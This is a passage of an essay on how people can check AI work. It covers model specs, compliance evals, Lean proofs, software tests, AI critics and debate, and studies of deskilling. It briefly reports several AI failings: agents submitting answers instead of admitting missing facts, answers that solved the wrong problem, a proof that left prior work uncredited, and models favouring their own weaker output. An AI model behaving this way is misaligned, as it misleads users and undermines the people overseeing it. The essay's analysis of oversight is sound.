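In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that if someone might later regret sending an angry email, the model can raise this, but it should not treat its prediction of what the person would decide as a decision they have already made. Anthropic says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic" when it disagrees.

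Engelbart would probably have welcomed much of this, since strengthening people's ability to understand and choose is close to what he called augmentation. But it isn't clear that the advice on asking questions would have helped the clinic manager. Both companies mainly want the model to ask when a request is unclear, and hers was clear. The model lacked a fact about the receptionists, and to ask about it, the model would have had to notice that it was unsure why the two groups of patients differed. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. The clinic case would have been a good example to include.

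The instructions also differ in how easily they can be overridden. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), a "guideline" is the weakest kind of instruction, and context alone can override it. An earlier version, whose headings Mowshowitz reproduces in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, classed expressing uncertainty and asking clarifying questions as guidelines. It ranked the rule against flattery higher, so only an explicit instruction could override that rule.

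Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules in the current version are still defaults that users and developers can change. So a company that sells booking software to clinics could plausibly tell the AI to give short answers and ask few questions, and the manager might never know.

### What the models do

The Spec describes an aim, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how far the models fell short of an earlier version. With the help of AI, OpenAI's researchers wrote 596 short conversations, each testing one of 225 points in the document. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each reply from 1 to 7, and a median grade of 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

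| Model | Compliant replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models clearly do better than GPT-4o, but GPT-5.4 Thinking still failed about one time in eight on simple, everyday requests not designed to trick it. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the figures do not weight conversations by importance or by how often such situations arise. The model that did the grading also got the top score, and it may have favoured its own style.

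An overall rate covers everything from following instructions to tone, so it is a poor guide to whether a model will admit that it lacks a fact. Trinh and colleagues counted how often agents asked for missing facts, which is more informative. On database tasks, Claude asked far more often than OpenAI's model, a larger difference than a reader of the two companies' documents would expect. Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge what it does not know, but when Claude got stuck and submitted an answer anyway, a user relying on that instruction would have been misled.

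## Handing part of the check to machines

However clearly an AI sets out its reasoning, someone still has to go through it. Starting with work that a machine can partly check can save that person time. In 1962 Engelbart recommended computer programming as the first kind of work to augment, partly because a programmer can run a program to answer the question "Does it actually work?", and few other complex designs are so easy to test.

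Machines can now check much more than programs. The table lists three kinds of machine check, from the strongest to the weakest.

| Check | What it takes in | What it guarantees | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | A statement and a proof in a formal language | The statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what they intended, and whether it matters |
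| Software tests | A program, sample inputs and expected results | The program gave those results for those inputs | Choosing the samples, and worrying about all the other inputs |
| AI critic | Almost any text | Nothing | Judging each objection, and finding what the critic missed |

### Proof assistants

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks formally written proofs. The user gives it definitions, a statement and a proof. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

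Lean checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it. A language model can produce a hundred unsound proofs of a statement, and Lean will reject them all without anyone reading them. In the clinic manager's calculation, Lean's false acceptance rate would be practically zero, and the check would take some computing time. Lean can also reject sound work, because it can't check a correct argument written in ordinary prose until a person or an AI translates it.

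An author can cheat by writing "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, or by adding an axiom that assumes the hard part. A simple search finds both. The kernel could also contain a bug, so cautious users run a second, independently written checker.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Euclid proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers, or in other words that for every number n there is a prime larger than n. Someone might write this in Lean as follows:

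```
theorem many_primes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → Nat.Prime p
```

In English, this means that for every natural number n there is a number p such that, if p is greater than n, then p is prime. It looks right, but you can prove it just by choosing p = 0. Zero is never greater than n, so the "if" part is false, and logicians count an "if ... then" statement as true whenever its "if" part is false. Lean accepts the proof. We learn nothing about primes from the theorem, because the same proof would work if we replaced "prime" with "both even and odd".

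The correct version has "and" (∧) in place of the arrow, so p must be both greater than n and prime. Zero no longer works, and Lean rejects the silly proof.

A definition can cause the same trouble. Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0. If the clinic manager's programmer uses these numbers to define free appointments as slots minus bookings, he can prove that the number of free appointments never falls below zero. He might conclude that the clinic never overbooks, even though it could have five bookings for three slots.

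Fifty of Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems similarly solved the wrong question. A person can find this kind of error only by comparing the statement with what it was meant to say. One useful trick is to replace a key word with nonsense, such as "both even and odd". If the proof still works, it did not depend on that word.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

Some results hardly need a proof assistant. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take each point to another by adding and multiplying its coordinates. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near a point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the map never folds or crushes the space around any point,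 as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* explains. According to the conjecture, every such map can be reversed.

A function of one variable shows what the check involves. The function f(x) = x³ − x takes −1, 0 and 1 all to 0, as three small sums prove. It cannot be reversed, because a result of 0 doesn't tell you which number went in. But it isn't a counterexample, because the slope takes the place of the determinant when there is one variable, and this function's slope, 3x² − 1, varies and is sometimes zero. A function with a constant slope is a straight line, and any line that isn't flat can be reversed, so the conjecture is true for one variable.

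Alpöge's map has three variables and passes both parts of the check. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, and it takes three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm the last coordinate of that result by hand, since the formula for it is 2x − 3x²y − x³z:

| Point (x, y, z) | 2x − 3x²y − x³z |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

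The other coordinates and the determinant take longer, but they need only school algebra and some calculus. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a short computer program that does the whole calculation. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also verified the map in Isabelle, another proof assistant, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

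Finding the map was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that the determinant of such a map could contain more than a thousand terms that vary from point to point, all of which must cancel. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. This is about the best case for a person judging an AI's proposals, because it hardly matters how the model arrived at the map or how often it had been wrong before.

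### Nine readers and one program

Most new results have no such quick check. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this conjecture.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, the mathematician Will Sawin puts the gain at roughly one per cent more pairs per point each time the number of points doubles. At that rate, the number of pairs per point would double only after about 70 doublings, when there would be more than a billion trillion points, so nobody can draw the arrangement and count the pairs. The conjecture is also about what happens as the number of points grows without limit, which no single arrangement could settle.

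Someone therefore had to read the proof, and nine outside mathematicians read and confirmed it. They also learned things from reading it that they would not have learned from a yes-or-no answer. The model had used tools from algebraic number theory, which they had considered far-fetched for a problem in plane geometry. Melanie Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that they recognised very similar ideas in earlier papers that the proof did not credit. She said it would be professional malpractice for a human who knew those papers to leave them uncredited.

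In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and this time Lean checked the main theorem. The conjecture was that any four-dimensional space with the same topology as a sphere is also the same in the stricter sense of smooth geometry. The model constructed an "exotic" sphere, which matches the ordinary one under a continuous, reversible map but not under any smooth one.

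GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³. It is smooth and reversible, but its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical slope at zero and so is not smooth there. One bad map proves little, since another might work, as the map that leaves every number unchanged does here. To show that a sphere is exotic, a proof has to rule out every possible smooth map, so a reader can't check it by plugging in three points.

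*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) counted 327,902 lines in the Lean release and found no "sorry" and no added axioms. Nobody has to read all those lines to rely on the theorem. Go Check Yourself, the site behind the audit, started with the final statement, which OpenAI had adapted from one in Lean's public library of mathematics, and confirmed that it is the negation of the conjecture. The site also plans to examine the definitions inside the proof. That would help people understand the argument, but it matters less for the main theorem, because the theorem's statement uses only the library's general notions of a manifold, a sphere and a smooth map, which definitions inside the proof cannot change.

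The Lean proof covers much less than OpenAI's release. OpenAI published six papers, and the lead paper uses Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory, to detect exotic spheres. The Lean proof uses a different method to establish that at least one exotic sphere exists. It leaves out the papers' further results, such as that there are infinitely many. A reader who sees "proved in Lean" beside the release could easily assume that every result was checked.

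Kim Morrison, who helped to develop the theory behind the lead paper, was delighted but regretted that this route has no Lean proof yet, joking, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison (2026), *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, includes a plan for writing the missing proof, invites people to point their AIs at it, and asks mathematicians who know the subject to correct the plan.

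Lean checks whether a theorem is true more reliably than nine readers do, since even careful experts can miss an error. But it could not have detected the uncredited ideas in the unit distance proof or shown that the method was surprising.

### Software tests

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose the clinic manager asks an AI for a program that works out the date of each reminder call, two days before the appointment. She tests it with 15 June and 20 October and gets 13 June and 18 October, which are both right. But the program only subtracts two from the day of the month, so for an appointment on 1 March it would give "−1 March".

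The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out that testing can reveal errors but can never show that there are none. Trying every input is rarely possible. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. A proof can cover all the inputs at once, so a proof assistant gives a stronger guarantee than testing.

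Good tests can still be very useful, as the translation of Bun showed. Tests also have an advantage over proofs for someone like the manager, who would struggle to judge a formal statement about dates but knows that a call for 15 June should go out on 13 June. Even people who use proof assistants can try a few examples like this to check whether a definition means what they think it does.

Some mistakes would get past both. Suppose a programmer corrects the arithmetic and proves that the program gives the date two days earlier for every day in the calendar. Two days before a Monday appointment is a Saturday, when the clinic is closed. The program does exactly what the manager asked, but her Monday patients still get no call.

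### AI critics

The advice to stop the reminder calls was a paragraph of English, which neither Lean nor a test can check, but another language model can. Much like Engelbart's Clerk, an AI critic reads a piece of work and lists possible errors. At the clinic, it might well have questioned the comparison between the two groups of patients, but only the receptionists knew the answer.

People seem to work better with machine critics. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer programs. On programs with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63 per cent of comparisons. The critic also invented errors, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and caught about as many real ones.

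Debate is a related idea, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers and a person decides. Julian Michael and colleagues tested it in 2023 with judges who could not read the story the question was about. Judges chose correctly 84 per cent of the time when two human experts argued against each other, and 74 per cent of the time when they heard a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without debate.

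These results are much better than those of Alicia Parrish and colleagues, whose readers gained nothing from arguments on both sides. One plausible reason is that the debaters in the later experiments answered each other over several rounds and could quote the story, with a program confirming that the quotations were genuine. This gave the judges a few facts they could rely on. The story also contained the answer. If two models had debated the reminder calls, both would have argued from the booking records, which didn't contain the answer.

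The models in these experiments are old, and current critics are surely better. But even a good critic raises many false alarms when most proposals are sound. Suppose the manager has 100 proposals, of which five are unsound, and a critic flags 80 per cent of the unsound ones and 20 per cent of the sound ones. It will flag four unsound proposals and 19 sound ones, so more than four in five of its warnings will be mistaken. If she rejected everything it flagged, she would lose a fifth of the sound proposals. She would do better to check the flagged proposals herself. That would give her 23 to check instead of 100, and leave only one unsound proposal unchecked.

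A second critic might catch an unsound proposal that the first missed. If each critic misses 20 per cent of unsound proposals and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4 per cent. If they make the same mistakes, both will still miss 20 per cent, and the manager will feel safer for no good reason. Two copies of one model are likely to be closer to the second case, and so is a model that reviews its own work. Aletheia's verifier, for example, passed many flawed answers.

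Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models tested by the research group Epoch AI preferred their own output to better human work, which is a further problem with letting them judge it. Epoch gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standards it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models in October averaged 65 per cent. Hong reports on six models in November, none of which met the standard for an employee on any task.

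If Epoch had let the models choose between the two, they would have tended to keep the worse one. This evidence comes from one organisation's tasks and concerns comparing finished work rather than spotting errors, so a model that overrates its own report might still find a wrong figure in it. But it is a good reason not to let a model decide whether its own proposal is good enough. A model from another company is probably a safer critic, though it may have learned some of the same mistakes from the same texts.

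### Solving problems and understanding them

Many mathematicians would want more than a perfect machine check. In September 2026, a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, often called the subject's Nobel Prize, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

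The medallists write that famous problems used to serve as landmarks because solving one was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until they could teach them to students. If AI companies produce true-or-false answers faster and faster, the answers may arrive without that process. The medallists fear that mass-producing answers could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

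Engelbart would probably have sympathised, because in his account the system exists to build a person's understanding, and a theorem that Lean has checked but nobody understands doesn't achieve that.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed but discovered a pattern in the differences between powers. (The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, which themselves differ by 2.) When a teacher later covered the topic, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have. That supports the medallists, but he objects that mathematicians vary. Some work on problems in order to understand, while others see understanding as a means to solving problems, and he doesn't want to tell the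 second group that they have the wrong temperament.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains sharper replies. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested. The proof classifying the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He regards a theorem proved by one machine and checked by another as simply one more tool. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most, but observes that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish. He finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at what the profession chose to reward.

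Nguyen seems right about anyone who only wants to use a theorem. An engineer who relies on a result needs to know that it is true and what it means, and Lean can settle whether it is true. His argument is weaker for someone deciding what to work on next, because that person needs to know why the result holds and which parts of the method might work elsewhere.

The Jacobian counterexample shows how much work can remain after a check succeeds. Lean and Isabelle had verified it by the end of its first day, but Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that it came with no explanation. They could explain which terms appear in the formula but not their coefficients.

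Tao got further by rebuilding the map from a simple operation, multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, A × B × C, so it can be split as A times BC, B times AC or C times AB. This is why the map takes three points to one. The construction also produces the original formula, apart from trivial changes of variable, although Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why one step works. He used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations, so AI can also help people find explanations when it gives answers without them.

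People and companies have put much less effort into that second use. Ravi argues that human understanding is likely to become the bottleneck, and that it needs its own tools, social norms and ways of assigning credit. OpenAI has acknowledged part of the complaint. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), the company describes taking advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and commits to better citations and clearer exposition in future releases.

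### Who writes the statement

A proof assistant checks the argument, which leaves a person to check the formal statement. That may mean reading ten lines instead of ten thousand, but an error in those ten lines can make the whole proof useless. AI is starting to write those lines too. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the arguments also formalised each of them in Lean. A model that misreads a question when it looks for an answer may misread it the same way when it writes the formal statement, and Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. So someone who knows the original question has to read the formal one.

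Suppose the clinic manager wants new booking software, and an AI writes it together with a proof that it never gives two patients the same slot. Lean can confirm this for every possible sequence of bookings, which testing could not do. She still has to check how the proof defines a slot. If a slot is a time of day, the software will book only one patient at nine o'clock even when three doctors are free. If it is a time with a particular doctor, the definition is probably what she had in mind.

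Then she has to decide whether she wants this guarantee at all. Some clinics book two patients into one slot because they expect one of them not to turn up. Her clinic's patients miss so many appointments that software proven never to double-book could leave her doctors idle for part of every day. An AI critic might point this out and estimate the hours lost, but she would still have to decide whether idle doctors are worse than a crowded waiting room.

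## Keeping people skilled enough to judge

To weigh idle doctors against a crowded waiting room, the clinic manager has to know how her clinic works. She learned this mostly by running it, including by apologising to patients who had waited an hour and misjudging how many would come on a Monday. If an AI system does more of this work, she will get less of that experience, and her successor may get hardly any.

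Engelbart's framework depends on training, the T in H-LAM/T. The people in his fictional demonstration gain skills by using the computer, and none seems to lose any.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of how automation can erode people's skills. It covers industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer runs the process and a human operator watches, taking over if something goes wrong.

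Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who only watches may have become an inexperienced one by the time she is needed. Her knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge argued that people build this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked, so classroom lessons cannot replace practice. Yet the operator has to take over just when something unusual is happening, which calls for more skill than usual.

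Bainbridge's paper is short and draws on other people's studies, with no experiment of its own. Its most worrying point for AI is that automation may depend on skills that later operators cannot be expected to have. The people watching automated plants at the time had once run them by hand, and there was concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills". A company could therefore automate its work and see no harm for years. For example, a clinic manager who once worked at the reception desk would know how the receptionists choose whom to call, but her successor, who has always had AI to analyse the bookings, might not.

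### Why a person may check less and less

Unlike Bainbridge's operator, the clinic manager can choose how much the computer does, and this can set up a feedback loop. As she gets out of practice, she catches fewer errors and takes longer over each check. Checking is then worth less to her, so she does less of it and gets further out of practice.

Every step in this loop can be sensible. Suppose 95 per cent of the AI's proposals are sound. A sound proposal gains the clinic 100 hours, and an unsound one loses it 500. The manager accepts 90 per cent of the sound proposals. While she is in practice, she also accepts 20 per cent of the unsound ones, and a check takes 5 hours. Once her skill has faded, those figures rise to 50 per cent and 8 hours.

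| | Yield if she checks | Yield if she trusts the AI |
|---|---|---|
| In practice | 75.5 hours | 70 hours |
| Out of practice | 65 hours | 70 hours |

Once she is out of practice, she does better by trusting the AI, so she stops checking. She loses more if the clinic later changes and only 80 per cent of the proposals are sound. Trusting the AI would then lose her 20 hours per proposal. Checking would be worthwhile again, but she would gain 14 hours instead of the 47 she once could have. She would also have to notice that the proposals had got worse, which is difficult when she has stopped checking them.

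Two experiments have each tested part of this loop. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. In Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions far more often than very experienced ones. Neither experiment followed the same people through the whole loop.

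### Endoscopists without their AI

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI program to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the examination date determined whether the program was on. The main comparison is between examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the program arrived and 648 in the three months after.

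The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. The fall is statistically significant, though its true size could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It remained when the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

But the centres also became much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more patients from the waiting list, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Hurried doctors might find fewer growths, and the study did not record how long they spent looking. Even with the AI program switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, no more than they had found before it was introduced. Such programs usually raise the rate, so perhaps the workload or the mix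 of patients had lowered it both with and without AI.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. To rule out other changes over time, they also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. That is reasonable, but it is also a reason not to call the fall "deskilling". Doctors who had got used to seeing growths marked for them may have looked less carefully, which should be easier to correct than a loss of skill.

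A longer study found no fall in detection rates. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises three years of work by 53 endoscopists, who performed 4,712 colonoscopies with or without AI. In the colonoscopies without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others did not change significantly. This study was not randomised either, but it makes the Polish result hard to treat as the normal effect of working with AI.

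### Programmers learning a new tool

The danger for learners is that they never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe a randomised experiment they ran at Anthropic. The 52 participants regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All participants then took a quiz without AI.

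The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic reports a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the group without AI. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code, which is what someone checking an AI's program has to do. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user, and probably learned from fixing them.

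Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they had done.

| Use of the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
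| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly find faults or confirm the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the better learners may just have asked better questions. Still, the people in the bottom row, who relied on the AI to check their code, learned least and took longest, which is a reason to be wary of handing checks to machines.

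The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz immediately afterwards. They received a flat fee and instructions to work fast, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job. The quiz did not test whether they could catch faults in AI-written code, although that seems likely to depend on the same knowledge.

### Students given answers or hints

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tested two chatbots with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without any help. The researchers randomly assigned each class to practise with only books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 that would give the answer, or with a version that gave hints instead. The chatbot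 scores in the table are estimates adjusted for the students' earlier grades.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Chatbot that gave answers | 42% | 27% |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

Compared with students who used books and notes, those whose chatbot gave answers scored 48 per cent higher in practice and 17 per cent lower in the exam. Those whose chatbot gave hints scored 127 per cent higher in practice, but their exam scores did not differ significantly. The students given answers did not think they had learned less, and those given hints wrongly believed they had done better in the exam. People who cannot tell that they have learned less have no reason to change how they use AI.

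The two chatbots also differed in accuracy. Teachers had supplied correct solutions and common mistakes to the one that gave hints, while the other was right only 51 per cent of the time when asked for the answer. Bastani and colleagues found signs that copying did more harm than the errors, but their experiment did not separate the two effects.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had 585 adults work through fraction problems with or without GPT-5, which had the correct solution to every problem. Everyone then attempted three more problems without it. People who had used AI solved 71 per cent of these, compared with 77 per cent for the others.

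In the first version of this experiment, the gap was almost three times as large, 57 against 74 per cent. The smaller gap is more trustworthy, because the first version excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by asking it for answers. Within the AI group, people who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. The two groups had started at a similar level, though participants again chose for themselves how to use the AI.

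### What office workers report

Outside the classroom, much of the discussion rests on a survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, note that confidence in evaluating the AI's output also went with more critical thinking.

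We would expect this if the feedback loop exists, since a person who loses confidence in her own skill would think less critically about what the AI gives her. But the survey relied only on self-reports, and Bastani's students were wrong about their own learning. Someone who is sure of her abilities may also be quick to describe herself as a critical thinker. The survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether anyone's thinking had got worse. And a person who gives little thought to a routine email that the AI nearly always gets right may be using her time well.

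### The case that better tools improve judgement

Engelbart would probably have objected to most of these experiments because they test people after taking the tool away, whereas he cared about what the person and the tool could do together. He also believed that better tools let people form better concepts, which he illustrated with the opposite case, a pencil made harder to use by tying it to a brick. A manager who can compare any two groups of patients in a minute might make hundreds of comparisons in a year. She might learn from the misleading ones to ask how each group was selected, and so judge more claims than before and judge them better.

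This objection is good where a reliable tool will always be available, but it is weaker for the final check, because the manager cannot rely on the model to flag its own errors. An accountant can forget long division, but she still needs to notice when a total is ten times too large.

Some evidence suggests that people can learn from AI. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people studying algebra or statistics to get hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Those given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given none, and about as much as those given the tutors' hints.

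*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. The paper identifies a pattern in their practice records that it associates with AI use. This pattern went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had made it into elite contests. Among newer users who reached one such contest, a larger shift towards the pattern went with better performance without AI. However, the contest does not allow AI, so people whose skills had suffered were unlikely to qualify. The result shows that some people combine AI use with great skill, but not that AI gave them the skill.

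*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find people's later unaided ability unchanged or lower after using AI, depending heavily on how they interact with it. It also warns that the large datasets on AI use mostly record how people apply skills they already have, and reveal little about whether they are forming new ones. So nobody can say yet whether AI is eroding skills on a large scale. Engelbart's claim is just as open, because it concerns concepts that people might develop over years, and most of the experiments lasted an hour or two.

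### Four remedies

**Hints instead of answers** have the best evidence, since two of the randomised experiments tested them directly. In both, though, people were practising mathematics to learn it, whereas the clinic manager wants to fix her appointments by Friday. If her model gives her only hints, she can ask another one. The benefit in Bastani's experiment was also modest, because hints avoided the harm that answers did, but students who got hints did no better in the exam than students who used books.

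**Attempting the task first** gives people practice even if they then take the AI's answer. The evidence comes mainly from classrooms without AI. In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur combined 53 studies and found that students who tried problems before a lesson on them generally understood the ideas better than students who had the lesson first. When Buçinca and colleagues made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, people accepted fewer of its errors, but the researchers did not test what people could do later without the AI. It would take the manager little effort to write down two or three possible reasons for the missed appointments before she asks the model, and then see which it left out.

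Bainbridge herself suggested **periodic unaided work**, in which operators would control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was not possible. This fits her argument about practice, but the endoscopy studies give it little clear support. The Polish doctors still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If they did lose skill, that much unaided work did not prevent it.

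One reason may be a lack of feedback. A doctor who misses a growth usually has no way of knowing, so she may not learn much from more unaided examinations. She might learn more by examining a recording alone and then seeing what the AI marks, though someone would have to confirm that the marks were right. It can also be hard to make people work unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, about a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the second, after explicit warnings.

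**Training with planted errors** addresses a different problem, people's tendency to overlook what they rarely see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools, in a task modelled on baggage screening. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. If an AI made fewer errors, the person checking it could likewise miss a larger share of them. Wolfe's group later found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find more of the rare targets afterwards.

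That is encouraging, but spotting a tool in a picture is very different from spotting a missing fact in an argument. General instruction about AI errors may not be enough, since planted errors still misled the doctors in Pakistan who had received it. Bainbridge also warned against making a working system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. It seems better to plant the errors in a separate exercise. The manager could review ten old proposals, some of them unsound, whose outcomes the clinic knows, and find out immediately which ones she misjudged.

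All of this takes time, which becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. If the clinic's AI makes one serious mistake a year, the manager will have to practise every month to be ready to catch it.

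## When the AI judges better than the person

A clinic manager who practises every month to catch one serious mistake a year will sometimes overrule the AI when it is right. If the AI is right more often than she is, her interventions may do more harm than its mistakes. This is the hardest objection to keeping human judgement as the final check, and more training or clearer explanations may not resolve it.

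Suppose the manager and the AI both predict whether each of 100 patients will turn up. She is right about 80 and the AI about 90. The table shows how their predictions would overlap if their mistakes were unrelated, and if they tended to make the same ones.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Mistakes with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the manager right | 8 | 2 |
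| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |

In the first column, the manager and the AI disagree about 26 patients. The clinic gets 80 predictions right if she always insists on her own and 90 if she always accepts the AI's. To do better than 90, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules the AI. She can do this even though she is the worse judge overall, as long as she knows when to trust herself. If she always knew, the clinic would get 98 right in the first column, but only 92 in the second.

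*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) models yes-or-no decisions like these mathematically. It also accounts for how correlated the person's and the AI's errors are, and how well each one's confidence tracks its accuracy. A manager who reads the AI's prediction before making her own is probably moving towards the second column.

### An interim stage

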